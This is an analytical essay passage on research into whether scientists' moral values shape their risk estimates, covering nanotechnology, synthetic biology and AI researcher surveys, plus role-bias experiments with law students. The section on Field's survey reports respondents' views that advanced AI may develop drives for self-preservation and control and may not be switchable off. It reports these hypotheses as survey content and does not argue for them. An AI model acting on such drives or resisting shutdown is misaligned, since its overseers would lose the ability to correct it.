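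Trust in scientists can be a reasonable basis for a belief about risk, and it is not a moral evaluation of nanotechnology. For example, a chemist who has never studied lungs has to rely on toxicologists to know what nanoparticles do to them. So the findings of Ho and colleagues offer little support for the idea that experts' moral views distort their risk ratings.

### Values and regulation

Scientists' values are more clearly linked to their views on regulation. *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* describes a 2007 survey of 363 leading US nanoscientists, run by a team that included two of the researchers behind the survey on responsibility. Scientists who saw more risk were more in favour of regulating nanotechnology, and women were more in favour than men. Economic conservatives were less in favour, but social conservatism made no significant difference. Scientists who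 thought advancing nanotechnology quickly was more important than protecting society from unknown risks also wanted less regulation.

Values, gender and scientific field together explained about 16% of the variation in support for regulation, and general ratings of risk and benefit explained another 7%. These figures don't show that values mattered more, because the researchers entered values into the model first, and the 16% therefore includes any variation that values and perceived risk both explain. If economic conservatives favour light regulation partly because they see less danger, for example, that part counts towards the 16%.

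Scientists' values can shape their views on regulation without distorting how they see the facts. Two nanoscientists could agree on the probability of every outcome and still disagree about regulation because one thinks that markets usually correct themselves or that the state should leave researchers alone.

The survey of 404 experts allows a more direct comparison, because respondents also judged whether government agencies were adequately prepared to control the risks in the same 14 situations. *Expert Views on Regulatory Preparedness for Managing the Risks of Nanotechnologies* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2013) analyzes the answers of the 254 respondents who said they lived in the United States. Social and political values had a small but significant effect on these answers, although they had dropped out of the model of the risk ratings.

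That is roughly what we would expect if experts' values affect their opinions about government more than their opinions about nanomaterials. But the two models controlled for different things, and whether an agency is prepared is partly a factual question. The regulators were the least likely to think the agencies were prepared, perhaps because they know their agencies' weaknesses better than outsiders do, or because they want bigger budgets.

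The synthetic biologists don't fit this pattern. Their politics predicted their moral views but not whether they thought existing regulations were sufficient. Among the 57 researchers who study ethical, legal and social implications, conservatives were more satisfied with the regulations (coefficients of 0.36 for research and 0.39 for applications).

Rose and colleagues suggest that people rely on values for questions outside their daily work. Synthetic biologists deal with the rules for synthetic biology all the time, but seldom have to decide whether the field is moral. This explanation fits the result for judges, whose cultural loyalties influenced their views on climate change but not their answers to legal problems. It fits less well with the result for nanoscientists, whose economic views did predict their support for regulation in their own field. The results may differ because the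 studies asked different questions. Someone can know from experience whether existing rules are sufficient, but whether a field *should* be regulated is more of a political question.

### Employers, disciplines and thin data

Scientists' views of risk also vary with where they work and what they studied. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic reported in 1992 that toxicologists in industry tended to see chemicals as less dangerous than toxicologists in universities did. In 1993, Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and that scientists' views of the risk also varied with their employer.

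These differences could come from values, since people with different values may choose different careers. They could also come from knowledge, since toxicologists study what chemicals do to living tissue, while engineers study what they do for a product. In the survey of nanomaterials experts, 85% of the developers were trained only in the physical sciences, compared with 14% of the health and environment group. After Beaudrie and colleagues controlled for gender, education, discipline and employer, the three groups' risk ratings no longer differed significantly.

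Where scientists work can also affect their opinions about rules. Corley and colleagues asked whether federal funding agencies should require laboratories to have guidelines protecting workers from nanomaterials. University scientists supported this less (3.95 out of 5) than scientists elsewhere (4.53). University laboratories depend heavily on federal grants, so many of these scientists would have had to follow the guidelines themselves.

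The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that sweeping claims about how experts perceive risk rest on thin data, often from a few people who weren't experts on the hazards they were judging. The later surveys are better in both respects. They reached hundreds of scientists and asked about technologies that those scientists worked on. But his objection still has some force:

- Most of the people contacted didn't reply to the nanotechnology surveys. The response rate among developers of nanomaterials was only 16%, although Beaudrie and colleagues blame out-of-date addresses for much of that.
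- The surveys of synthetic biologists and of nanoscientists' responsibilities measured perceived risk with a single question, so noise may have weakened the correlations they found.
- Each survey questioned people once, so none of them can show whether a scientist's values or her view of the risks came first.

Survey results conflict on whether experts worry more than the public. Ho and colleagues found that the public saw more risk in nanotechnology than experts did, but Beaudrie and colleagues cite an early study in which experts were more worried than the public.

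### What carries over to AI researchers

AI researchers who think AGI is more dangerous will probably also find it less morally acceptable, as synthetic biologists do with their own field. Good reasoning would lead to this correlation if researchers are giving all-things-considered evaluations, which include risk. The surveys of other scientists give much less reason to expect risk estimates to correlate with *inherent* evaluations, mainly because they hardly measured them. Political ideology and religion are poor substitutes, since an atheist and a devout Catholic could both think it wrong to create minds in order to own them.

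The size of the correlation may not carry over to AI researchers either. About 84% of the synthetic biology researchers agreed that their field is morally acceptable, and almost all the nanoscientists thought theirs was useful. AI researchers seem to disagree more, about whether anyone should build AGI and about the risk. Correlations tend to be larger when people differ more, so the correlation could be stronger among AI researchers even if the psychology is the same.

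AI researchers also have less evidence to check their risk estimates against. A nanoscientist whose moral views have led her to exaggerate how much a particle damages lungs can find out by exposing mice to it, but nobody can run an equivalent experiment on AGI.

AI researchers have an advantage as subjects because many of them are used to stating probabilities, which should make it easier to separate what they believe from what they want governments to do. But the probabilities they state aren't always considered estimates. If Ruth says 30% mainly to convey that she is alarmed, and Daniel says 1% to convey that he isn't, their answers are closer to risk ratings than to probability estimates.

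It would be worth asking AI researchers the same question about other technologies. Suppose Ruth also gives unusually high risk ratings to vaccines, nuclear power and mobile phones. Her 30% estimate may then come more from a general tendency to see danger than from her beliefs about the ethics of AGI. If her other ratings are ordinary, that explanation is less likely, and it makes more sense to ask whether she has better evidence about AI or stronger moral feelings about it.

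## What do surveys of AI researchers show?

Four surveys have asked AI researchers about the dangers of AI and about something close to its merits. None asked whether building AI is wrong in itself, but the answers give some idea of how closely researchers' opinions on different questions are linked. In one survey, these links were weaker among experts than among the public.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues compared the views of 119 academic AI experts with those of 1,100 members of the German public in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025). The journal *AI & Society* has since published a version of the study, *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). Bao's doctoral dissertation, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), analyzed answers from 2,199 scientists at US institutions who had published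 on AI. The largest of the four surveys, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), covers 4,260 researchers in 92 countries who have published on AI. Field's survey of 111 experts is the smallest, but it covers AGI in the most detail.

| | Respondents | Share of those invited | A question about risk | The nearest thing to a moral question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
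| Brauner and colleagues | 119 | about 26% | How risky would this development be for you personally? | Would it be positive or negative? |
| Bao | 2,199 | about 8% | How likely is AI to worsen inequality? | Is a discovery in itself neither good nor bad? |
| Field | 111 | about 10% | Are catastrophic risks overstated? | When should we build AGI? |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | about 4% | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | Should AI's creators be responsible for its effects? |

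The low response rates matter because people with strong opinions about AI and society are probably more willing to spend 15 minutes answering questions on the subject. O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. About 5% of the 99,516 people they invited finished it, and about 4% are in the final data. The 26% response rate for Brauner's survey also makes it look better than it is, because the researchers started with their own academic contacts and asked people to pass the invitation on.

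### Risk and benefit

Brauner and colleagues gave each participant 15 short scenarios, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do in the next ten years. The scenarios ranged from "AI promotes innovation" to "AI considers humans as a threat". For each one, participants used six-point scales to rate how likely it was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative if it happened. Brauner and colleagues call the last rating "value". They then averaged each person's ratings and calculated how the averages were correlated across people:

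| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk and benefit** | −0.30 | −0.64 |
| **Risk and value** | −0.42 | −0.75 |
| **Benefit and value** | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| **Likelihood and risk** | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| **Likelihood and value** | 0.39 | 0.04 |

In both groups, people who saw more risk saw less benefit, as the affect heuristic predicts. But the correlation was less than half as strong among the experts.

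With only 119 experts, that difference might be luck. A test devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher can check this. It converts each correlation *r* into a new number, ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), because the margin of error of the new number depends almost entirely on the sample size. The experts' correlation (−0.295 before rounding) becomes −0.304, and the public's (−0.639) becomes −0.756, so the difference is 0.452. The standard error of the difference is

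√(1/(119 − 3) + 1/(1,100 − 3)) = 0.098

The difference is therefore about 4.6 standard errors. If the true correlations were equal, a gap that large would occur about four times in a million. The test assumes that everyone answered independently, which may not be quite right for experts who recruited each other. Even if the 119 experts' answers provided only as much information as 60 independent ones, the difference would still be 3.3 standard errors.

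The gap between the experts and the public is almost certainly real, but expertise in AI may not cause it. The experts were mostly men and had a median age of 36.5, while the public sample was about half women and had a median age of 51. The experts also answered in English and the public in German. It would be fairer to compare the AI experts with young German scientists in another field, such as chemistry.

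Noise could also weaken the experts' correlation. For noise to explain the whole gap, the experts' answers would have to be less than half as reliable as the public's. That seems unlikely for people answering questions about their own field, but the random assignment of scenarios makes it less unlikely. An expert who was given "divides society" and "supervises our private life" would appear more worried than a colleague who was given self-driving cars, even if they agreed about everything. The experts' ratings varied more between scenarios than the public's did, so the choice of scenarios affected their results more. Brauner and colleagues have published their data, so someone could correct for this.

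Taken at face value, the gap counts against the idea that AI experts' moral views and risk estimates align especially closely because the experts feel knowledgeable. The evidence is only indirect, since a judgment of benefit is not a moral evaluation.

The scientists in Bao's study showed even less sign of a link. They rated how likely AI was to have ten effects, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). Bao used four of the benefits, such as strengthening the US economy and improving people's health, and four of the risks, such as threatening personal liberties and displacing workers. These ratings are closer to factual beliefs about risk than ratings of how "risky" something is would be, because they cover only how likely an effect is. The benefit a scientist expected explained just 0.8% of the variation in the risk they expected, a correlation of about 0.09 in size. After Bao allowed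 for politics, news habits, age, gender and field, the coefficient was −0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

The two surveys' results probably differ partly because of the questions they asked. Brauner's experts judged the risk and usefulness of the same event, so a low opinion of it could easily affect both ratings. Bao's scientists judged separate events, and a person can reasonably expect AI both to put people out of work and to cure diseases.

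A correlation near zero doesn't rule out an influence of feeling, however. Some people expect AI to change a great deal, for better and worse, and this makes risk and benefit ratings rise together. It can hide a tendency for liking or disliking AI to push them apart. Suppose four researchers rate AI's overall risks and benefits from 1 to 7:

| | Risk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects big changes, likes AI** | 4 | 6 |
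| **Expects big changes, dislikes AI** | 6 | 4 |
| **Expects small changes, likes AI** | 2 | 4 |
| **Expects small changes, dislikes AI** | 4 | 2 |

Among people who expect the same amount of change, those who dislike AI rate its risk two points higher and its benefit two points lower. Yet the correlation across all four is exactly zero.

### The ambivalent majority that isn't quite one

Bao also used latent class analysis to sort the scientists into groups with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, the *ambivalent* (41%), thought both the risks and the benefits were likely. Another 23% were supportive (high benefit, low risk) and 21% were skeptical (low benefit, high risk). The remaining 15% gave middling or low ratings to both.

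The supportive and skeptical groups together make up 44% of the scientists, only slightly more than the ambivalent group alone. If moral coherence were very strong, nearly everyone should be supportive or skeptical. A similar analysis of the American public in 2020 found 29% ambivalent, 33% negative and no purely supportive group.

Bao and two colleagues published a new analysis of the scientists' survey in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2025. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, it again found 41% of scientists to be ambivalent, compared with 21% of the public. But the skeptical share of scientists fell from 21% to 9.5%, and the share with middling views rose from 9% to 29%. Both analyses used the same data, so the sizes of the skeptical and middling groups evidently depend a lot on the statistical method.

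Ambivalent researchers aren't necessarily evidence against moral coherence. The theory predicts that people will bring their factual beliefs into line with their moral view of AI only if that view is firm. If the 41% mostly think that AI is neither right nor wrong in itself, their mixed beliefs fit the theory. Bao's survey has no question that would settle whether they think this.

Many surveys can't detect ambivalence because they ask people to weigh risks against benefits in a single answer. A researcher who expects enormous benefits and slightly smaller dangers gives the same answer as one who expects modest benefits and no danger. In O'Donovan's survey, 87% of researchers said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or that the two are balanced, and 9% said the risks outweigh the benefits. In a UK government survey, the figures for the public were 57% and 28%. Pew Research Center (2025)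 found that 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them, while among US adults 24% expected benefit and 43% expected harm. Pew cautions that its expert results represent only the experts who responded.

Researchers' optimism in these surveys seems to come more from their views of the benefits than from their views of the risks. Bao's scientists rated the benefits about a point more likely than the public did, but rated the risks similarly. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to choose from a list of possible harms, and the researchers' top three were the same as the UK public's: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

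A general liking for AI should raise researchers' estimates of its benefits and lower their estimates of its risks. In Bao's survey, it seems to have raised only the benefit estimates, if it had any effect. Brauner's experts did rate the risks lower than the public, perhaps because the experts were thinking of risks to themselves.

### Good, bad and likely

Brauner's "value" rating is the closest of the survey's questions to a moral evaluation, but it isn't very close. Someone might rate AI-driven cars as positive because he hates driving. Respondents also had to assume that the scenario had come true, so they were rating its results, not whether anyone ought to bring it about.

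Among both the experts and the public, people who saw more risk gave lower value ratings, as we would expect if they were reasoning soundly. When judging value, the experts weighted perceived benefit about three times as heavily as perceived risk, while the public weighted it about twice as heavily as risk.

Risk and benefit together explained 82% of the variation in the public's value ratings but only 55% of the variation in the experts'. Some of the remaining 45% must be noise, but some might come from considerations other than risk and benefit, such as an inherent evaluation. For example, an expert might give a low rating to "AI decides about our death" because she thinks no machine should make that decision, however well it does so. The survey didn't ask for reasons, so we can't tell how much inherent evaluations contributed.

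Experts often judged a scenario's risk separately from its usefulness and value. They rated the scenario in which AI "destroys many jobs" as likely and fairly risky (56 and 46 on a scale from −100 to 100), but also as slightly useful (13) and about neutral in value (3). The public rated it as similarly likely and risky, but useless (−14) and bad (−34). Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so the averages are rough.

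In one respect, the experts' answers were more strongly correlated than the public's. Experts who thought the scenarios would be good also tended to think them more likely, with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.04 for the public. This difference is about 3.9 standard errors by Fisher's test, so it is probably not due to chance either.

The obvious explanation is wishful thinking, a form of motivated reasoning. If Daniel thinks AGI would be wonderful, he may find it easy to believe that we will get the wonderful version. But chance differences in which scenarios each expert rated could also have contributed. The experts considered some of the worst scenarios very unlikely, including AI destroying humanity (−76 for likelihood, −81 for value). They thought self-driving cars both likely and good (60 and 50). So an expert who was given several scenarios like the second would have high averages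 for both ratings, and one who was given several like the first would have low averages for both, even if neither was thinking wishfully. The public thought AI destroying humanity was much less unlikely (−20), so this scenario would have had less effect on their results.

Another, more innocent explanation is that people who build useful things know how much work is going into them. They may reasonably expect that work to be more likely to succeed than society is to become lazy, since nobody is trying to make society lazy.

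### Politics and the neutrality of science

Bao's survey measured three kinds of values: political ideology, deference to scientists (agreeing that they know best what is good for the public), and the belief that science is the best way to understand the world. These are general outlooks, not moral views of AI. Still, we might not expect them to predict factual beliefs about AI if those beliefs came purely from evidence.

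They did predict them, though not very well:

| | Expects AI's risks | Expects AI's benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **More conservative on the economy** | −0.07 | 0.10 |
| **More conservative on social issues** | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| **More deferential to scientists** | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| **Believes more in science as a way of knowing** | −0.03 | 0.22 |

These coefficients are standardized, like those for the synthetic biologists. Together, the values explained 4.6% of the variation in expected risk and 8.6% of the variation in expected benefit beyond what demographics explained.

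In the first three rows, an outlook that goes with expecting more benefit also goes with expecting less risk, as moral coherence predicts. But the effects are small, and they are hard to interpret because of which outcomes Bao listed. The risks included worsening inequality and giving some people too much power, which liberals tend to worry about. The benefits included national security and fighting terrorism, which conservatives tend to care about. People who care about a problem may know more about it, or may count more things as examples of it. The signs might have been reversed if the list had included, for example, weakening religious faith as a risk and reducing poverty as a benefit.

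The best single predictor of expected risk was how closely the scientists followed political news (0.16), rather than any of these values. News could shape both scientists' opinions about society and their beliefs about how AI affects it, or worried people may read more news.

One of Bao's questions comes closer to inherent morality. It asked whether "a discovery is in itself neither good nor bad", so that only its use matters, which is the statement that Corley and colleagues put to nanoscientists. Bao compared the groups' average answers on a five-point scale to this and two related statements:

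| | Ambivalent (high risk, high benefit) | Supportive (low risk, high benefit) | Skeptical (high risk, low benefit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A discovery is neither good nor bad in itself** | 3.76 | 3.85 | 3.37 |
| **Scientists are responsible for how others use their discoveries** | 2.73 | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| **Advancing AI quickly matters more than protecting society from its unknown risks** | 2.29 | 2.70 | 1.83 |

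On the first two statements, the ambivalent scientists answered like the supportive ones, although they saw about as much risk as the skeptics. The skeptics differed from both groups in expecting little benefit. So seeing AI as dangerous was not by itself associated with doubting that science is morally neutral. This agrees with the result for nanoscientists, whose risk ratings were almost unrelated to their answers.

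Moral coherence could explain this, because scientists who feel AI is bad in itself should come to see it as both dangerous and useless, as the skeptics do. But the skeptics were also the most liberal group, and their politics might explain their views of both science and AI. The difference is at most about half a point, and on average even the skeptics leaned towards neutrality.

Risk did matter for the third statement, which is about policy. As one would expect if they reasoned soundly, the ambivalent scientists were less willing than the supportive ones to put speed ahead of protection, and the skeptics were less willing still.

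### Tools and agents

Field's respondents rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and many of their answers were correlated. People who agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to want AGI sooner and to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. Another set of answers fits a view of AI as an uncontrollable agent, in which advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

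Field describes these as two distinct worldviews, which may overstate how separate they are. The clusters are sets of correlated statements, not groups of people, and Field linked two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25. With a threshold that low, many people could hold views from both clusters. For example, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

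Answers to the statement that we can always turn AIs off had one of the clearest links to whether and when respondents wanted AGI. The average answer was 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who thought we should never build it. Only 7% of respondents, at most eight people, chose "never", so their average could easily have been somewhat different.

Moral coherence predicts this kind of fit between a factual belief (whether an off switch will work) and a partly moral one (when to build AGI). But doubting the off switch is also a good reason not to want AGI, and Field's survey can't show which opinion came first.

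Asking whether some AIs may be moral patients is a more promising way to separate these explanations, because the question is about ethics but not about danger. Respondents who agreed that some AIs may be moral patients were more likely to expect drives for self-preservation (a correlation of 0.33) and less likely to say catastrophic risks are overstated (−0.24). At first sight, this moral view seems to go with a belief in greater danger.

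But people can believe that an AI could be harmed without believing that it is wrong to build one. If the moral belief had raised people's risk estimates by making AGI seem wrong, it should also have made them want AGI later or never, but the belief had almost no relation to when or whether they wanted AGI. A simpler explanation is that people who imagine future AI as something like an animal expect it to have both welfare and a will to survive. The weaker of the two correlations might also be due to chance, since Field compared the moral patient question with many others.

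### Familiarity with the arguments

Most of Field's experts didn't know much about AI safety research. One concept Field asked about was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that advanced AIs would seek things like self-preservation whatever their final goals, because these help with almost any goal. Of the experts, 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. So the share who had at least heard of it was more than 37%, and possibly much more, rather than the 21% given in the paper's abstract.

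Experts who knew the concept better were less likely to think that AIs can always be turned off (−0.30) or that catastrophic risks are overstated (−0.23). Results were similar for *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of those who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the arguments. If so, people's beliefs would be following what they had read, which would be a good sign for their reasoning. However, someone who already finds AI frightening has more reason to read about how it might go wrong, and someone who finds the idea silly probably won't. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, who know the concepts from their work and presumably chose that work because they were worried.

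Familiarity with the three safety concepts was also much less closely related to whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, with correlations ranging from −0.06 to 0.09. This suggests that researchers can think a danger deserves attention without having read much about it.

Field's survey included a small experiment that could have helped. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the nine statements again:

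- an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why advanced AI might not do what people want
- a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that deals mainly with other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which didn't mention AGI or extinction and served as a comparison

Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to separate from chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Field thinks people may have been defensive, or may find it hard to revise a whole worldview. That may be right, but only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so only a large difference would have been noticeable.

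Field's texts were largely about what might happen, unlike Liu and Ditto's essays on the death penalty. If the texts had changed people's risk beliefs, ordinary persuasion would have been enough to explain the change.

### What worries them most

In summer 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to write down their biggest worry about AI, then sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Alignment and control problems made up 4% of answers, and existential risk made up 3%.

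O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology and worry about how people will use it. That is a reasonable reading of their concerns, but we can infer little from it about their probability estimates. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still worry most about misinformation because she already sees it every day.

One result from the same survey fits poorly with moral coherence. About half of the researchers (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, but they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who disagreed). If enthusiasm for AI made people play down its dangers, this group should have worried less about catastrophe.

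These comparisons are between groups, however, so the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable could include some who want to hurry and aren't afraid, and a few others who are afraid and don't want to hurry. Taking AGI seriously probably makes both attitudes more likely. Researchers who didn't think AGI was inevitable were more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%), which makes sense if they consider talk of AGI part of the hype.

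Researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which might reflect self-interest or inside knowledge. But they were about as likely as university researchers to say that most people don't understand the potential risks. They mentioned jobs slightly more often (9% against 7%) and hype more often (7% against 4%), and they hardly mentioned the environment. 43% of company researchers and 47% of university researchers said AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training on their work. We might have expected a much larger gap here if self-interest were shaping all of company researchers' moral views.

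Two thirds of all respondents agreed with the moral view that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts. The scientists in Bao's survey, by contrast, leaned slightly on average against being responsible for how other people use their discoveries (2.79 out of 5). The wording probably explains much of the difference. Respondents may not have counted themselves among "the people who create AI systems", especially the three quarters who work in universities.

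### Why none of them measures inherent wrongness

Suppose Ruth has a colleague, Omar, who also puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%. Ruth thinks building AGI is wrong in itself, while Omar sees nothing wrong with it in principle and would gladly build it if it were safe. Their inherent evaluations differ sharply, but they could give identical answers to most of these questionnaires.

In Brauner's survey, Ruth and Omar would both rate an AI that escapes human control as negative, because both dread that outcome. Both could tell O'Donovan and colleagues that the risks outweigh the benefits and that losing control worries them most. In Field's survey, Ruth would answer that we should never build AGI. Omar might answer "eventually, but not soon", but if he were more pessimistic and doubted that anyone could ever make AGI safe, he would answer "never" too. Their answers to Bao's statement about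 discoveries might differ if Ruth applied it to AGI, but she may well think that most discoveries are innocent and that AGI is an exception.

A survey can also measure a value and a factual belief without showing how they are related. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. The first is a factual belief, though not about harm, and the second is a priority. Those percentages are consistent with anywhere from 53% to 76% of respondents giving both answers. At 53%, everyone who thought current methods could produce AGI would also have put the balance of risk and benefit first, whereas at 76%, nearly all of them would have put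 AGI first.

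## Could jobs and self-selection explain the pattern?

Suppose Ruth works for a charity that studies the dangers of AI, while Daniel works for a company that is trying to build AGI and owns shares in it. Their jobs might explain why each one's moral view matches their risk estimate:

- *Selection.* Ruth and Daniel already held their views and chose jobs to suit them.
- *Interest.* Each job rewards one estimate more than another, with money or status, and their beliefs have drifted towards the one that pays.
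- *Self-justification.* After taking their jobs, they came to believe that they had done the right thing and that the facts supported it.

Explanations based on self-interest or self-justification require a job to change what someone believes, whereas self-selection doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Experimenters have tested whether beliefs change in this way by giving people a side to argue for or a reason to think badly of somebody, though apparently not with AI researchers.

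### How selection creates a fit

Self-selection can make moral views and risk estimates correlate among AI researchers even if they don't correlate among the people who could have entered the field. Consider a hypothetical group of 400 computer science graduates, with 100 in each of the four combinations of moral view and risk belief. Those who think building AGI is right and safe have a good reason to build it, and 50 of them enter the field. Another 50 enter because they think building it is wrong and dangerous and want to prevent a disaster. Of those who think it is right but dangerous, 30 enter and the rest stay away because of the danger. Only 10 of those who think it is wrong but safe enter, since they don't want to build AGI and see no disaster to prevent.

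The correlation between thinking AGI is wrong and thinking it is dangerous is zero among all 400 graduates but 0.46 among the 140 who entered the field.

Researchers' choice of employer within the field doesn't affect that figure, but it does affect the results of a survey of a single employer. If most researchers who think building AGI is wrong work for charities and universities, a survey of one company might find hardly any link between moral views and risk estimates, because nearly everyone there has the same moral view.

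It is reasonable to avoid building something you think is dangerous, so none of this is a bias. But it can make average risk estimates misleading. If five members of a team put the risk at 2% and five put it at 20%, the average is 11%. If three of the more worried members resign, the average falls to about 7% without anyone having learned anything new about AI.

### Giving people a side

Lawyers choose their clients, much as AI researchers choose their employers, so a lawyer might take a case because they are already confident in it. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues ruled this out in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) by assigning sides at random.

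*Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) describes the experiment. Students worked in pairs on a case in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Both students read the same material, adapted from a real case in Texas. They knew that a judge had also read it and decided on an award, but they didn't know the award was $30,560. Each student privately wrote down what settlement would be fair and guessed the judge's award, with a $1 bonus for a guess within $5,000 of it. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and legal costs rose every five minutes.

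Some students learned which side they were on before they read the case. In this group, the two sides disagreed significantly about both the judge's award and a fair settlement. The others learned their side only after reading the case and writing down their judgments, so those judgments could have favoured it only by chance.

A questionnaire at the end gives a fairer comparison, because by then everyone had a side. The students rated how important a judge would find eight arguments for the motorcyclist and eight for the driver. According to Landeo, the students who had known their side while reading showed more bias and were less likely to settle.

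According to Autor's (2006) lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, the reasoning behind the design is that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. If that is right, AI researchers who studied the risks before they had an employer should be somewhat protected from this bias, although they read most of the new evidence after they have one.

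The effect may be smaller than it first seemed. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their side first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful, which seems too favourable a reading.

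The students made a factual judgment about how much the judge awarded and a moral judgment about how much would be fair. Being on the motorcyclist's side apparently raised both answers, so students who thought a large payment was fair would also tend to expect a large award, even if neither belief had influenced the other. A job could affect an AI researcher's moral view and risk estimate in the same way. The parallel isn't perfect, because some students may have thought a fair settlement was whatever a judge would order.

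### How little it takes

The students in the motorcycle case stood to gain a few dollars, but the 391 law students in Spamann (2020), *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had no money at stake. In groups of three, they acted out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading, with one student as the government's lawyer, one as the accused's lawyer, and one as a justice. Most of them learned their role in class, about 40 minutes before answering a short survey on who would win.

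More than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those who had argued against it. The justices were in between. In two of the six classes, half the students first read a reminder to answer as neutral observers, but it made no detectable difference.

Spamann points out that such a gap is evidence of bias even if nobody knows the right answer, because random assignment leaves no other reason for the two groups to differ. But the gap doesn't show which group is biased, or whether both are. The same would be true of a gap in AI risk estimates if someone could assign researchers to employers at random. Without random assignment, a gap between researchers at companies and those at charities isn't evidence of bias.

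The students had nothing to gain from their predictions, so arguing for a side may be enough to change a belief. Spamann also notes that such biases persist after people give up the role, when any motive has gone. If AI researchers resemble these students, how often Daniel has to explain to outsiders why his company's work is safe may affect his beliefs more than the value of his shares does.

Professionals' risk assessments also seem to depend on who they think hired them. *More Than a Feelin'* (Knutson et al., 2015) describes research in which psychological experts assessed criminal defendants from identical case facts. Experts who believed the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who believed the defence had. This is perhaps the closest parallel to AI researchers, since the experts were judging how dangerous someone was. However, they may have given scores they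 didn't believe in order to please a client.

### Can people correct for their side?

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the motorcycle case to 49 pairs of business students and asked about half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Among the other pairs, the motorcyclist's side predicted an award $21,783 higher on average than the driver's side did, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Among the pairs that listed weaknesses, the gap was $4,676, which is small enough to be due to chance, and 4% failed to settle.

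Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, tried a similar exercise with 468 law students. The exercise reduced the bias in their predictions of what a court would award, but not in their judgments of what would be fair. So if Ruth listed reasons why 30% might be too high, she might lower her estimate without changing her mind about whether building AGI is wrong.

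She might not lower it, however. Stark and Milyavsky report that the exercise didn't work when other researchers tried it on practising lawyers with real cases, perhaps because those lawyers had more invested in the outcome. A reward for accuracy may not help either. In another experiment they describe, students playing prosecutors or defence lawyers could win €100 for correctly predicting the court's ruling, but their predictions were just as biased.

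Warning people about the bias also failed. In earlier research that Babcock and colleagues describe, people who learned about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Ruth would probably find it easier to believe that Daniel's shares affect his judgment than that her own job affects hers.

### Beliefs that excuse taking more

Self-justification is a little different, because the belief has to make an action seem acceptable. Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015), in *Conveniently upset*, studied this with a "corruption game" based on the dictator game, in which one player decides alone how to divide some tokens with another. In their version, the recipient could accept a side payment that reduced the total available to the two players.

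The experimenters allowed some dictators to take more of the recipient's tokens than others could. Those dictators took more and were also more likely to believe that the recipient had accepted a side payment, even when they could win a prize for guessing correctly. Di Tella and colleagues conclude that people avoid being generous by persuading themselves that the other person doesn't deserve it.

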